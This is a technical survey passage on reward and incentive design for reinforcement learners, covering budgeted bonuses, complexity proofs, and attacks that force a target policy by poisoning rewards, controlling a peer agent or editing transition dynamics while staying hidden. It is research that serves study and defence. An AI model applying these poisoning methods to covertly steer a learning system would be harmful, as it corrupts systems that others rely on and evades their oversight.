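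In the action-hacking task, the best admissible policy heads for the goal worth 10, while the local search chose the one worth 5. Banihashem and colleagues explain that the designer then mainly has to offset the difference in value between these two goals, because the learner can reach the goal worth 50 from the start only 20% of the time. In the grass task, the local search sent the learner to the other goal, which gave a lower true score but was easier to enforce.

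When Banihashem and colleagues varied λ and ε, the local search also did at least as well as both QGreedy and forcing the best admissible policy. A larger λ favoured forcing the best admissible policy, as expected given its high true score. A larger ε hurt that approach more than the other two, which account for how hard a policy is to force.

These results show an improvement over simple alternatives, but the experiments did not compute the optimum, so we don't know how close the local search came to it. The tasks are also tiny, and both algorithms need a table of every state, action and transition. Banihashem and colleagues leave extensions to larger environments for future work.

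### Later methods for related problems

More recent work has mostly addressed related problems rather than improving these two algorithms. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a mixed integer linear program to place bonuses that steer a learner towards desired states. It expresses the learner's optimality as linear conditions, with 0-or-1 variables selecting which inequalities must hold with equality. The solution stays away from the boundary where the learner would change its behaviour, so it tolerates ties and small errors in the designer's model of the learner. The margin ε has a similar purpose in admissible policy teaching.

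A mixed integer program could also solve the surrogate on small grids. Each permitted action would have a binary variable indicating whether the designer has chosen it, and the constraints that make an action optimal would apply only if its variable were 1. The running time could grow exponentially, but it might be possible to compute the exact optimum on a grid with 24 states, which would show how far the local search result is from optimal.

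Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues let the attacker accept several policies in a linear MDP if those policies all visit the same states. Without this condition, the attacker might find rewards that work for one policy, but the learner might prefer the first action of another, which could lead to a state where the attack has no effect. Even with the condition, the target policy is a variable in their optimisation program, and the program is convex only once that policy is fixed.

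Other methods, based on gradients, suit larger problems but generally find only local optima. A small change in rewards can make an optimal learner switch abruptly from one action to another, so its behaviour has no useful gradient. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (2024) avoids this by assuming that the learner also receives a bonus for randomness, which makes its policy change smoothly with the rewards. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers payments to several learners whose combined behaviour matters to the designer, and tests an algorithm in a gridworld. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) handles a learner whose rewards are unknown by estimating them from its behaviour.

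A learner that randomises in this way gives every action a nonzero probability, so changing the rewards by a finite amount can make a forbidden action rare but cannot rule it out. With the altered rewards from the one-state example, a learner that chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(reward/0.1) still takes the forbidden action about 27% of the time.

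## Budgets and restrictions on the reward function

The designer in the last two sections could change the rewards by any amount and tried to keep the change small. An organisation that pays for its incentives usually has a fixed budget and wants the best behaviour it can buy. Its problem is then to optimise the learner's behaviour subject to a limit on the size of the change.

Ben-Porat and colleagues study this problem with a principal and an agent. The agent chooses the policy, and every action gives a reward R^A to the agent and a separate reward R^P to the principal. An episode lasts H steps, without discounting. Before it starts, the principal may attach bonuses R^B to state-action pairs. Write V(π, R) for the expected total of the rewards R under policy π. The principal's problem is

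maximise V(π, R^P) over R^B and π
subject to: π maximises V(π′, R^A + R^B) over all policies π′,
R^B(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a, and Σ R^B(s, a) ≤ B.

This is a bilevel problem because the agent's maximisation is nested inside the principal's. Without bonuses the problem is easy, and the principal gets whichever of the agent's optimal policies suits it best. It is also easy to find the smallest bonuses that induce a given policy, but hard to choose which policy to induce.

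### Why a budget leads to knapsack

The hardness proof uses a simple MDP in which the agent first moves at random to one of n states, each with probability 1/n, and then goes left or right. Going right gives both parties a reward of 0. Going left in state i gives the agent −c_i and the principal v_i. Without bonuses, the agent always goes right. A bonus of c_i for going left makes it indifferent, and it breaks ties in the principal's favour. A smaller bonus doesn't change its choice, and a larger one wastes budget. The principal's expected return is therefore 1/n times the total value of the states where it offers a bonus, and the bonuses can sum to at most B. This is the knapsack problem with values v_i, weights c_i and capacity B.

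Suppose the budget is 8 and the three states have (c, v) = (3, 5), (4, 6) and (4, 6). The principal does best by paying in the two states that cost 4, which uses the whole budget and gives a total value of 12. A greedy principal would instead start with the state that gives the most value per unit of cost. It would pay 3 in the first state, which gives 1.67 per unit, and then 4 in one of the others, which give 1.5. The remaining 1 is too little to pay in the last state, so the total value is 11 and the principal's expected return is 3.67 instead of 4.

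This proof works even if the agent's actions don't affect what happens next, since left and right could lead to the same final state. The hardness of ruling out actions relies on rewards shared between states, whereas here only the budget links the states. Savas, Gupta and Topcu (2020), in *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design*, note that earlier work had used knapsack to prove a budgeted problem NP-hard. The reduction also works if the principal pays only for the bonuses that the agent collects, because the agent reaches each state with the same probability and so every cost is divided by n.

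### Stochastic trees

Ben-Porat and colleagues found two classes of MDPs in which the principal can get close to the optimum. One is the stochastic tree, where each state can be reached directly from only one other state, although chance may decide which branch the agent follows.

In STAR, the algorithm for trees, the principal makes the agent take an action by offering a fixed bonus. The bonus equals the difference in optimal action value, computed without bonuses, between the agent's best action and that one, so the agent's expected return from that state doesn't change. Bonuses further down the tree therefore don't alter the bonuses needed higher up, and the principal can treat each subtree separately.

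STAR divides the budget into units of ε and works from the leaves to the root. For every state and every possible budget b, it calculates the best return the principal can get from that point on. It tries each action, subtracts the amount the action requires (rounded up to a whole unit) from b, and finds the best way to divide the remainder among the states that may follow. In the example above, with units of 1, the first state gives the principal a return of 5 for any budget of at least 3, and the others give a return of 6 for any budget of at least 4. At the root, STAR compares all the ways of dividing 8 units and chooses 0, 4, 4.

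Rounding up can waste part of a unit in each state. With a budget of B + ε|S|, STAR gives the principal at least the best return that was possible with B. If each state has at most k children, the running time is

O(|A|·|S|·k·(B/ε)³).

Setting ε = αB/|S| limits overspending to a fraction α of the budget and makes the running time O(|A|·|S|·k·(|S|/α)³). Lowering the limit from 10% to 1% can therefore make the algorithm take 1,000 times as long, but the running time remains polynomial.

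The separation would fail if two states could lead to the same third state. The first two might need different bonuses in the third, and a single bonus there could make both routes more attractive, as the bonus in room Z did earlier.

### Deterministic processes

States may have several parents in the other class, but every action leads to one known state. A policy then amounts to a path. To make the agent follow a path, the principal can pay the loss of each action on it, and these losses add up to the difference between the agent's best possible return and its return on that path. If π^A is the policy that the agent would choose without bonuses, the principal can afford a policy π exactly when

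V(π, R^A) ≥ V(π^A, R^A) − B.

In an example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, the agent's preferred path gives the agent a reward of 8 and the principal 2. Another path gives the agent 7 and the principal 3.5, so the principal needs a budget of 1 to induce it. With a budget of 2, the principal can induce a path that gives the agent 6 and the principal 5.

The principal now looks for the path that gives it the highest return among those that leave the agent with enough. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that this is still NP-hard by a reduction from the weight-constrained shortest path problem, the problem of finding the shortest path through a network while keeping the path's total weight below a limit.

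Their algorithm, DFAR, works backwards from the end of the process. For each state it stores the pairs of returns, one for the agent and one for the principal, that some path from there achieves. It discards a pair if another is at least as good for both parties and better for one. If all rewards are multiples of ε and lie between 0 and 1, at most 2H/ε pairs remain in each state, however many paths there are. DFAR then finds the exact optimum. If no path can return to a state, it does so in time

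O(|S|·|A|·(H/ε)·log(|A|·H/ε)).

For other rewards, DFAR first rounds them to multiples of ε. It then needs a budget of B + Hε to come within Hε of the best return for a budget of B. With five steps and ε = 0.01, the extra budget and the loss in return are each at most 0.05. A process with cycles needs a separate copy of each state for every time step, which multiplies the running time by H and lets the principal offer different bonuses at different times.

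Ben-Porat and colleagues compared DFAR with a search over all paths on 10,000 random processes, each with five layers of ten states. DFAR's average performance was always at least as good as the guarantee, and its results approached the optimum as ε decreased.

DFAR's test of whether the budget is large enough fails when transitions are random, because a bonus counts in full towards the budget but the agent receives it only some of the time. In the knapsack example, the principal posts bonuses of 8, while the agent's own expected return falls by only 8/3.

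### How close an approximation can get

Knapsack is one of the easiest NP-hard problems. If costs are whole numbers and the budget isn't huge, it can be solved exactly using a table of all possible budgets, so the hard instances need numbers with many digits. Large instances are often easy to approximate as well. *Large-Scale Trade-Off Curve Computation for Incentive Allocation with Cardinality and Matroid Constraints* (2026) considers companies that divide incentives among many people, such as a ridesharing firm running several campaigns. Solving this problem exactly is NP-hard, but the best fractional solution, which may buy part of an incentive, is very close to the best whole one. It is therefore practical to keep an approximate curve of profit against budget up to date as the incentives change.

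The three-state example shows why. If the principal could include a quarter of the last state and gain a quarter of its value, the greedy choice would reach 11 + 1.5 = 12.5. No selection of whole states can exceed 12.5, so the greedy total of 11 is at most 1.5 below the optimum. With thousands of states of similar value, the loss from leaving out one partial state would be negligible relative to the total.

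A designer who must rule out certain actions has to rule out all of them, so in the exact-cover reduction, rewards that still favour the forbidden action in even one element state are unacceptable. A principal in the same position would lose only that state's share of its return. This is why the approximation factor in Banihashem and colleagues' theorem grows with the size of the MDP, while STAR and DFAR can come arbitrarily close to the optimum.

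Their guarantees do not extend to every budgeted problem. In the earlier layout, chance sends the agent to one of several element states, and actions there lead to shared subset states. Suppose that going from an element state to a subset state gives the agent a reward of −1 and the principal a reward of 1. A bonus of 1 in a subset state is then enough to make the agent go there from every element state that leads to it. With a budget of k, the principal has to find the k subsets that together contain the most elements, which is the maximum coverage problem. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much more than 63% of the best result. An objective that rewards partial success therefore helps, but the close approximations depend on the structure of trees and deterministic processes.

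### When every acceptable policy must win

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues consider a designer who has no budget limit and no original rewards to preserve. The designer lists the acceptable deterministic policies and wants to know whether any reward function makes every policy on the list score higher than every policy off it. In a stricter version, all the listed policies must also tie for the best score.

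Admissible policy teaching is non-convex because the designer can choose which policy will outperform the others. Here, every listed policy must outperform every unlisted one. Each such pair gives one linear inequality on the rewards, and the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex set.

In the one-state example with true rewards of 0.2, 0 and 1, the smallest change had a Euclidean norm of 0.636 when it was enough for either permitted action to beat the forbidden one by 0.1. Requiring both to do so makes the smallest change easier to find, because it takes only a single convex program, but increases its norm to 0.829. The resulting rewards are 0.433, 0.433 and 0.333.

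Abel and colleagues keep the number of inequalities small by comparing the listed policies only with the "fringe", their term for unlisted policies that differ from a listed one in exactly one state. With 10 listed policies, 20 states and 5 actions, there are at most 800 fringe policies and 8,000 inequalities. A linear program then maximises the smallest gap between a listed policy and a fringe policy, and a suitable reward function exists exactly when that gap can be positive.

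Comparing the listed policies with the fringe is enough, for much the same reason that comparing a single target policy with its neighbours was enough. Any policy can be made optimal by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering its score. Suppose every listed policy beats every fringe policy. A sequence of such changes that starts on the list can't leave it, because the first unlisted policy would be a fringe policy with a lower score. So some listed policy is optimal. No unlisted policy can also be optimal, because changing the listed optimal policy into it, state by state, would pass through an optimal fringe policy, which contradicts the assumption. A sequence that starts off the list must therefore end on it, and the last policy before it enters the list is on the fringe. That fringe policy scores at least as much as the starting policy, so every listed policy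 beats the starting policy too.

Some lists fail the test. Suppose there are two states with two actions each, and the learner should take action 1 in exactly one state. The acceptable policies are (1, 2), which takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and (2, 1), which does the reverse. If actions don't affect transitions, the scores of these two policies add up to the same total as the scores of (1, 1) and (2, 2), so the acceptable policies cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones. The fringe argument rules this out for any transitions, because changing (1, 2) into (2, 1) one state at a time always passes through an unacceptable policy. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) discusses the same example in a study of rewards with several components.

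Such failures are common. Abel and colleagues tested random lists of policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some lists had no suitable reward function. This happened more often when the listed policies differed more from one another. A designer who wants one reward function to work in several environments can put all the inequalities into one linear program, but that program may have no solution even if each environment has one on its own.

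The test takes polynomial time in the length of the list, which can be very long. In an ergodic MDP, however, a designer who only wants to forbid certain actions doesn't have to list the acceptable policies. The bounding functions from the section on forcing one policy give an upper limit on the score of any policy that takes a given forbidden action. The same inequalities reversed, for permitted actions only, give a lower limit on the score of every admissible policy. Requiring the lower limit to exceed each upper limit by ε produces a convex program of polynomial size. Its solution also satisfies the constraint of admissible policy teaching, although its objective value may be far above the minimum. The designer can therefore handle a huge number of acceptable policies, as long as they don't have to choose among them.

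### Rewards with only a few possible values

The linear program can return any real numbers as rewards. Limiting rewards to an interval would keep the problem convex, but a designer may have only a few values available, such as 0 for failure and 1 for success. The average of two permitted reward functions may then not be permitted, which would make the problem non-convex.

Abel and colleagues prove that such a restriction can make reward design NP-hard. In their theorem, the input is a list of inequalities between policies rather than a set of acceptable policies, and the task is to decide whether some reward function that depends only on the next state satisfies all the inequalities. The proof covers rewards of 0 and 1.

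The reduction starts from a version of 3-SAT in which each clause contains either only plain variables or only negated ones. The MDP has a single decision. Each action leads at random to one of several final states, so its score is an average of their rewards. The construction has three parts:

- **Constants.** Action a₀ leads to one final state and a₁ to another. Requiring a₁ to beat a₀ forces their rewards to be 1 and 0.
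- **Variables.** Each variable has two final states, one for "true" and one for "false", and an action that leads to either with probability ½. This action must score strictly between a₀ and a₁, so exactly one of the two states has a reward of 1.
- **Clauses.** Each clause has an action that leads to the final states for its three alternatives with equal probability. This action must beat a₀, so at least one alternative holds.

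Suitable rewards therefore exist exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. For negated clauses, the published proof instead requires the action to score below a₁, which would ensure only that at least one of the three alternatives is false. Using the same condition for all clauses, as above, corrects this slip.

This instance is trivial if rewards are unrestricted. The designer can give every "true" and "false" state a reward of ½, which satisfies all the inequalities whether or not the clauses have a solution.

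A small change to the construction gives the same hardness for lists of acceptable policies. One acceptable action reaches the final state of a₁ with probability 0.3, one unacceptable action reaches it with probability 0.1, and both otherwise reach the final state of a₀. The acceptable action must score higher, so the final state of a₁ again has a reward of 1 and that of a₀ a reward of 0. The clause actions are also acceptable, so they must score above 0.1, which requires at least one true alternative. For each variable, an unacceptable action reaches its "true" and "false" states with probability 0.2 each and the final state of a₀ otherwise. It must score below 0.3, so the two states cannot both have a reward of 1. Under these conditions, every acceptable action scores at least 0.3 and every unacceptable one at most 0.2. Requiring all acceptable policies to score higher than the unacceptable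 ones is therefore NP-hard with rewards of 0 and 1, whereas with real-valued rewards it is a linear program.

### Changing as few rewards as possible

An attacker may care about how many rewards it alters rather than how much it alters them, for instance because someone might inspect a random sample. The number of altered rewards isn't a convex function. If two solutions each alter one reward, but not the same one, their average alters both.

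The usual substitute is the L1 distance, which often produces sparse solutions. When Ma and colleagues used it in a grid world, the attack with the smallest L1 distance changed 12 of 124 rewards. In another of their environments, raising a single reward by 3.27 was enough. These attacks minimise the total change, so another attack might alter fewer rewards by larger amounts.

Other sparse problems have received more attention. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) formulates the choice of a limited number of important states as a discrete optimisation problem and solves it greedily. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes maximising sparsity as hard in general but gives an efficient method for a special case, finding rewards that explain an observed policy and change as rarely as possible over time. Working backwards from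 the last step, the method extends each interval for as long as one constant reward function can explain the behaviour, then starts a new one. This relies on the possible changes being ordered in time, and altered entries in a table have no such order.

There seems to be no published complexity result for forcing a target policy by altering the fewest rewards, though work on inverse optimisation may contain one under another name. A short reduction from set cover suggests that the problem is NP-hard if rewards may change by any amount. Suppose that each element and each subset has its own state. In an element's state, the target action leads to the state of a random subset containing that element, while the alternative leads to a separate dead end and is initially better. The attacker has to alter at least one reward that affects each element's state. A large enough increase in the reward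 at one subset's state makes the target action better for every element in that subset, and no other single change does this for more than one element. The fewest alterations therefore equal the fewest subsets that cover all the elements, and finding that number is NP-hard. If the attacker instead minimises the L1 or Euclidean distance between the original and altered rewards, the problem is a convex program.

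### Exact solutions with integer variables

A principal or designer can solve many of these hard problems exactly if the MDP is small enough. Wu and colleagues consider a defender who places decoys in a computer network to mislead an intruder. Within a budget, the decoys act as bonuses on certain states, and the defender wants the intruder to visit those states as much as possible.

The intruder's best response is the solution of a linear program over occupancy measures. An occupancy measure m is optimal exactly when there is a function V on the states such that, for every state-action pair,

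V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + x(s) + γ · Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

and either m(s, a) = 0 or this inequality holds with equality. Here x(s) is the bonus in state s. Everything is linear except the "either … or". A mixed integer program replaces it with a variable z(s, a) that is 0 or 1. If z is 0, the program forces m(s, a) to be zero, and if z is 1, it forces equality. An MDP with 20 states and 5 actions needs 100 such variables. Trying all their combinations would be hopeless, but solvers can discard many at once by dropping the integer requirement and checking the best value still possible. In the knapsack example, the fractional bound of 12.5 shows that a total of 12 is optimal, because all the values are whole numbers.

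An exact solution can still be fragile. The total of 12 relies on an indifferent agent helping the principal. Without that help, the principal would have to pay slightly more than 4 in each of two states. A budget of 8 wouldn't cover both, so the best total would be 11. Wu and colleagues prove that optimal bonuses with some room for error exist if the principal can achieve the best result without spending the whole budget. With a budget of 8.1, for instance, the principal could pay 4.05 in each of the two states. A second mixed integer program finds these robust bonuses.

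The more recent *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) addresses a related problem in which the leader chooses actions rather than rewards. It solves a mixed integer program at each step of a dynamic program, with the follower's best response as a constraint. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* instead uses an iterative method with a convergence guarantee, and allows the agents to have several optimal policies.

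Integer programs also help when the principal doesn't know the agent's rewards. Savas and colleagues study a principal with no spending limit who wants the agent to reach a target with the highest possible probability, at the lowest worst-case cost. The agent looks only one step ahead and belongs to one of several known types, each with its own rewards. If the principal can adapt its offers to the agent's past choices, the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. If the principal must make one fixed offer for each state-action pair, the problem is NP-complete, and a mixed integer program can solve it using integer variables for the action each type takes in each state.

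If there is only one type, the principal knows how much it must offer for each action and can find the smallest sufficient offers in polynomial time. The same is true if one type always demands at least as much as the others, because any offer that persuades this type also persuades the rest.

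## Forcing a policy through another agent or through the dynamics

Most of the attackers and designers so far changed rewards, which is impossible when the learner computes its rewards internally and nobody else can edit them. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore study an attacker who controls a second agent, the learner's peer, during training. The reward function stays the same, but it depends on what both agents do, so the learner adapts to the policy the attacker chooses for the peer. To stay hidden, the attacker tries to minimise the distance between this policy and the peer's default policy.

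### A matching game

In the simplest example from Mohammadi and colleagues, the two agents each act once. The peer plays a or b, and the learner plays a, b or "no-op" (doing nothing). The learner earns 1 for matching the peer, 0 for a mismatch and r, which is between 0 and 1, for no-op. By default the peer plays a, so the learner does too. The attacker wants the learner to prefer no-op by a margin of ε.

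If the peer plays a with probability p, the learner's three actions are worth p, 1 − p and r. The attack succeeds only if

r ≥ p + ε and r ≥ 1 − p + ε.

Either p or 1 − p is at least 0.5, so a peer policy can work only if r ≥ 0.5 + ε. Even then the peer has to randomise, because a learner can always earn 1 by matching a predictable peer.

With r = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, p must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest successful attack lowers p from 1 to 0.6, which changes two probabilities by 0.4 each, a total of 0.8. An attacker who could edit rewards would only have to raise r to 1.1, and could do this however small r was initially.

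In longer interactions, a learner facing a fixed peer policy is in an ordinary MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities are averages over the peer's actions. The attacker can change only the weights in those averages.

### Why the constraints stop being linear

Write π₁(s, b) for the probability that the peer takes action b in state s, and R(s, b, a) for the learner's reward when it takes action a at the same time. The learner's score under a deterministic policy π is

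ρ = Σ μ(s) · π₁(s, b) · R(s, b, π(s)),

where the sum runs over states and peer actions. The attacker's choice, π₁, appears directly in this sum. It also affects the occupancy measure μ, because the peer's actions help determine which state comes next. The constraints therefore contain products of unknowns, and the set of successful attacks need not be convex.

Suppose the learner can take the target action, which gives a guaranteed reward of 0.2, or gamble. If it gambles, the peer's behaviour leads to a second state with probability p and, in that state, gives the learner a reward of 1 with probability q. Ignoring discounting, the gamble is worth pq, so with ε = 0.1 the attacker needs pq ≤ 0.1. Both p = 1, q = 0 and p = 0, q = 1 satisfy this, but their average, p = q = 0.5, makes the gamble worth 0.25, so the learner takes it.

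Finding a peer policy that forces the target policy is hard, but checking a proposed one is still easy, because the learner faces an ordinary MDP once the peer's policy is fixed. The attacker compares the target policy with its neighbour policies or, in an environment that isn't ergodic, solves one planning problem per deviation.

### Encoding 3-SAT in the peer's policy

Mohammadi and colleagues prove by reduction from 3-SAT that it is NP-hard to decide whether any successful peer policy exists. A literal is one of the alternatives in a 3-SAT clause, such as "x₁ is true" or "x₁ is false".

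The agents move at random from the starting state to one of m clause states. There the peer picks one of the clause's three literals, and both agents move to that literal's state.

In a literal state, only the learner's action matters. In the state for "x₁ is true", the target action leads to the value state of x₁, while the other action gives a reward of γ immediately and ends the game. In the state for "x₁ is false", the target action ends the game with no reward, and the other action leads to the value state.

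In a value state, the peer's action determines the learner's reward. One action gives 1 + K and the others give −K, where K = εm/((1 − γ)γ³). In all other states, the penalty for departing from the target policy is so large that the learner never does so.

Let v be the learner's expected reward in the value state of x₁. In the "true" state, the target action is worth γv and leaving is worth γ, so the learner follows the target policy only if v is above 1. In the "false" state, the target action is worth 0 and the alternative is worth γv, so the learner follows the target policy only if v is below 0. Both conditions cannot hold, so a successful peer can lead the learner to at most one of the two literal states for each variable. The peer's choices in the clause states therefore describe a consistent assignment that satisfies every clause. Conversely, any satisfying assignment gives the attacker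 a successful peer policy, because K is just large enough to produce a margin of ε.

Take the formula

(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃)

with γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. Then K is 3.2, so the peer can give the learner either 4.2 or −3.2 in a value state, or anything in between by randomising. If only one clause leads to a given literal state, the learner spends a share of 0.0625 of its discounted time there. A margin of 0.1 in score then requires a difference of 1.6 in action value. The table shows three of the peer's possible choices.

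| Literal picked in the first clause | Literal picked in the second clause | Expected rewards needed in the value states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | not x₁ | At least 4.2 and at most −3.2 for x₁ | Fails |
| x₁ | not x₂ | At least 4.2 for x₁, at most −3.2 for x₂ | Works |
| x₃ | x₃ | At least 2.6 for x₃ | Works |

The requirement in the last row is weaker because both clauses lead to the same literal state, which doubles the time the learner spends there.

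Two clauses like these always have a solution. If every clause contains three different variables, each rules out only one-eighth of the possible assignments, so it takes at least eight clauses to rule them all out. The eight clauses on x₁, x₂ and x₃, one for each way of negating the variables, rule out every assignment. Whatever the peer picks in those eight clause states, it leads the learner to both literal states of some variable, so the attack fails.

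### What follows from hard feasibility

An attacker with unlimited control of the rewards can always force the target policy, and in admissible policy teaching only a low-cost solution is hard to find. An attacker who controls a peer may be unable to find any solution. This also rules out any approximation guarantee, because an algorithm that always came within some factor of the minimum cost would have to return a successful attack whenever one existed, and so would solve 3-SAT.

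A defender gains little from this hardness, because certifying that no peer could force a dangerous policy requires answering the same NP-hard question.

### When the peer cannot affect the transitions

If the peer influences only the learner's rewards, the occupancy measures are again constant and the score is linear in π₁. Mohammadi and colleagues show that the attacker's problem is then a convex program if the target policy visits every state. With 20 states, 5 learner actions and 3 peer actions, the program has 60 unknown probabilities and 80 margin constraints.

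The learner's averaged rewards are linear in the peer's probabilities, so the bounding functions used earlier for states the target policy never visits extend this to non-ergodic environments.

In the other convex case that Mohammadi and colleagues identify, neither agent affects the transitions. Each state is then a separate game like the matching game, except that the required margin is ε/μ(s). The attacker can solve these games one at a time.

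Even in the convex cases, an attack may not exist. The attacker can check by using a linear program to find the peer policy that gives the target policy its largest guaranteed margin. If this margin is at least ε, the attacker can mix that peer policy with the default one until the margin is exactly ε. In the matching game with r = 0.7, the default policy gives no-op a margin of −0.3, and an even mixture of a and b gives it 0.2. A weight of 0.8 on the even mixture gives a margin of 0.1, and the peer then plays a with probability 0.6, as before.

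Mohammadi and colleagues use this mixture to derive an upper bound on the minimum cost. In the matching game, the bound is 1.6, twice the true minimum, because it ignores the overlap between the two policies. They also prove a lower bound for any environment, based on how much a given change in the peer's policy can alter the learner's rewards and transitions. In the matching game, this lower bound is only 0.15.

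### Searching for a peer policy

For the general problem, Mohammadi and colleagues propose an algorithm called conservative policy search. It treats the occupancy measures as constants for one step at a time:

1. Compute the occupancy measures of the target policy and its neighbours under the current peer policy.
2. Holding these fixed, solve a convex program that trades the cost of the attack against the margin. No action probability may change by more than a small amount δ.
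3. Compute the true margin under the new peer policy, and repeat.

The algorithm finally returns the lowest-cost peer policy it has found whose true margin is at least ε. The limit δ matters because the occupancy measures from the first step are accurate only for peer policies close to the current one.

The experiments used δ = 0.01 and 200 iterations, enough for a probability to move from 0 to 1. In a navigation task with nine states, both agents choose left or right, and the learner gains 5 when they agree and loses 5 when they don't. The peer goes left by default, and the attacker wants the learner to go right everywhere. In an inventory task, the learner restocks a warehouse that holds up to nine items, while the peer sets the demand, which is uniformly random by default. The attacker wants the learner to restock to seven items.

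The search found attacks with much lower cost than simple hand-written peer policies. It also did better than two other versions, one that ignored cost and one that removed the limit on each step by setting δ to 1. Large steps were particularly unreliable in the inventory task, which is not ergodic. On a laptop, each iteration took about 0.04 seconds for navigation and 0.44 seconds for inventory, so full runs took roughly 8 and 88 seconds.

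Attacks required larger changes as ε increased, and in some settings the search found no attack. These failures don't prove that no attack exists, which is consistent with the hardness theorem.

For larger environments, which need neural networks instead of tables, Mohammadi and colleagues replace the fixed margin with a penalty proportional to how much better the learner could do than the target policy. Their second algorithm, alternating policy updates, keeps a simulated learner. In each round, it trains this learner against the current peer, then updates the peer to reduce the penalty while still imitating the default policy. The simulated learner gets five times as much training as the peer in each round so that it stays close to a best response.

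They tested this on two tasks, one on a line and one in a plane, in which the learner earns more reward the closer it is to a goal. In the plane, the learner also loses reward for being near the peer. The target policy keeps the learner some distance from the goal. For each setting, they trained five peers and then five new learners against each peer. Training took 35 to 38 minutes per peer and about eight minutes per learner.

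With a large enough penalty weight, the method forced the target behaviour more successfully than the simple alternatives, and usually at lower cost. In the plane, the learners ended up at almost the same average distance from the goal as the target policy. But a variant that left the simulated learner untrained did about as well there, so the benefit of alternating training is clear only on the line. In the navigation task, the methods did not differ significantly.

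### Changing the transition probabilities directly

An attacker may instead be able to alter the environment's dynamics. Rakhsha and colleagues give the example of inventory management, where supply and demand determine the next state. For an ergodic MDP and a learner that maximises average reward, they look for the smallest change in transition probabilities that makes the target policy outperform every neighbouring policy by ε. Each probability must stay above a small fixed fraction of its original value, which keeps the MDP ergodic.

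Rewards are now constants, but the transitions determine the occupancy measures. The flow equations multiply the unknown transition probabilities by the unknown occupancy measures, so the problem is generally non-convex. It may also have no solution. For example, a policy's score is a weighted average of rewards, so if no two rewards differ by ε or more, no dynamics can create a margin of ε.

Rakhsha and colleagues instead solve a restricted problem in which the attacker leaves the transitions for the target policy's own actions unchanged. The target policy's score and action values for its own actions are then fixed. Consider the neighbour that takes action a in state s. After each visit to s it follows the target policy until it returns, so the expected return time T(s′, s) from each next state s′ is also fixed. The share of time that the neighbour spends in s is one divided by the average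 length of a round trip:

1/m(s, a) = 1 + Σ P(s, a, s′) · T(s′, s).

As before, the target policy beats this neighbour by ε exactly when the value of its action in s exceeds that of a by at least ε/m(s, a). Both the value of a and 1/m(s, a) are linear in P(s, a, s′), so the constraint is linear.

Each constraint involves the transitions of only one state-action pair, so the attacker can solve |S|(|A| − 1) small convex programs separately, each with |S| variables. If a wrong action leads to state X with probability 0.6 and to state Z with probability 0.4, and X is worth 10 more than Z under the target policy, the attacker can lower the action's value by 2.5 by moving a probability of 0.25 from X to Z. A solution exists if the attacker could make each troublesome action bad enough by sending nearly all of its probability to the least valuable state.

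Solving the restricted problem took 0.034 seconds on a chain of four states and 1.17 seconds on one of 100 states. But an attacker who may also improve the target policy's own transitions can sometimes succeed with much smaller changes. To search for such attacks, Rakhsha and colleagues generate random changes to the dynamics that raise the target policy's score, then solve the restricted problem from each starting point. This search took roughly 100 times as long on both chains. On the four-state chain, they found transition attacks infeasible for margins above 0.85.

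In an extended version of the work, Rakhsha and colleagues let the attacker change rewards and transitions together, with a cost of C_r per unit of reward change and C_p per unit of probability change. Lowering a reward by 1 lowers the action's value by 1 and costs C_r. Moving a probability x from X to Z changes two probabilities by x each, so it costs 2x·C_p and lowers the action's value by γx times the difference in value between X and Z. Changing transitions is therefore cheaper when

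γ · C_r · [V(X) − V(Z)] > 2 · C_p.

With γ = 0.9 and equal unit costs, changing transitions costs less than changing rewards only if the two states differ in value by more than about 2.2. If they differ by 10, moving a probability of 0.1 from the better state to the worse one costs 0.2 and lowers the action's value by 0.9, while a reward change with the same effect costs 0.9. The attacker can always make up any remaining difference by changing rewards, so an attack always exists. The joint problem is non-convex in general but becomes convex if the attacker leaves the target policy's own rewards and transitions unchanged.

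### The complexity of transition attacks

In 2023, Mohammadi and colleagues noted that nobody had formally analysed the complexity of attacks that change only transitions, or of reward attacks when rewards must stay bounded. For bounded rewards and a single target policy, we can already decide in polynomial time whether an attack exists by using the convex programs described earlier.

Deciding whether an attacker can force a target policy by editing transitions is NP-hard in one version of the problem. The proof changes the 3-SAT construction slightly, so that each value state gives no reward itself but leads to one of two new states, where the learner earns (1 + K)/γ or −K/γ. The peer now affects only the transitions, so we can replace it with an attacker who edits them directly. This attacker may choose the probabilities in the clause and value states, but only among the next states that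 the construction already allows there. The learner has to agree with the target policy only in the states that policy visits. The same argument as before then applies.

This argument does not cover Rakhsha and colleagues' problem, in which the attacker can redirect any action to any state. Such an attacker could bypass the construction's value states and send the learner wherever the target policy required. This extra freedom may or may not make the general problem easier.

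### Commitment in stochastic games

Choosing a peer's policy is similar to a Stackelberg problem, in which a leader publicly commits to a strategy and a follower then plays a best response. The leader usually maximises its own reward and has no target policy for the follower, so hardness results for Stackelberg problems do not apply directly to forcing a target policy. However, Mohammadi and colleagues based their reduction on one in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games* (Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, 2012).

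A one-shot example shows why commitment helps. The leader's reward comes first in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

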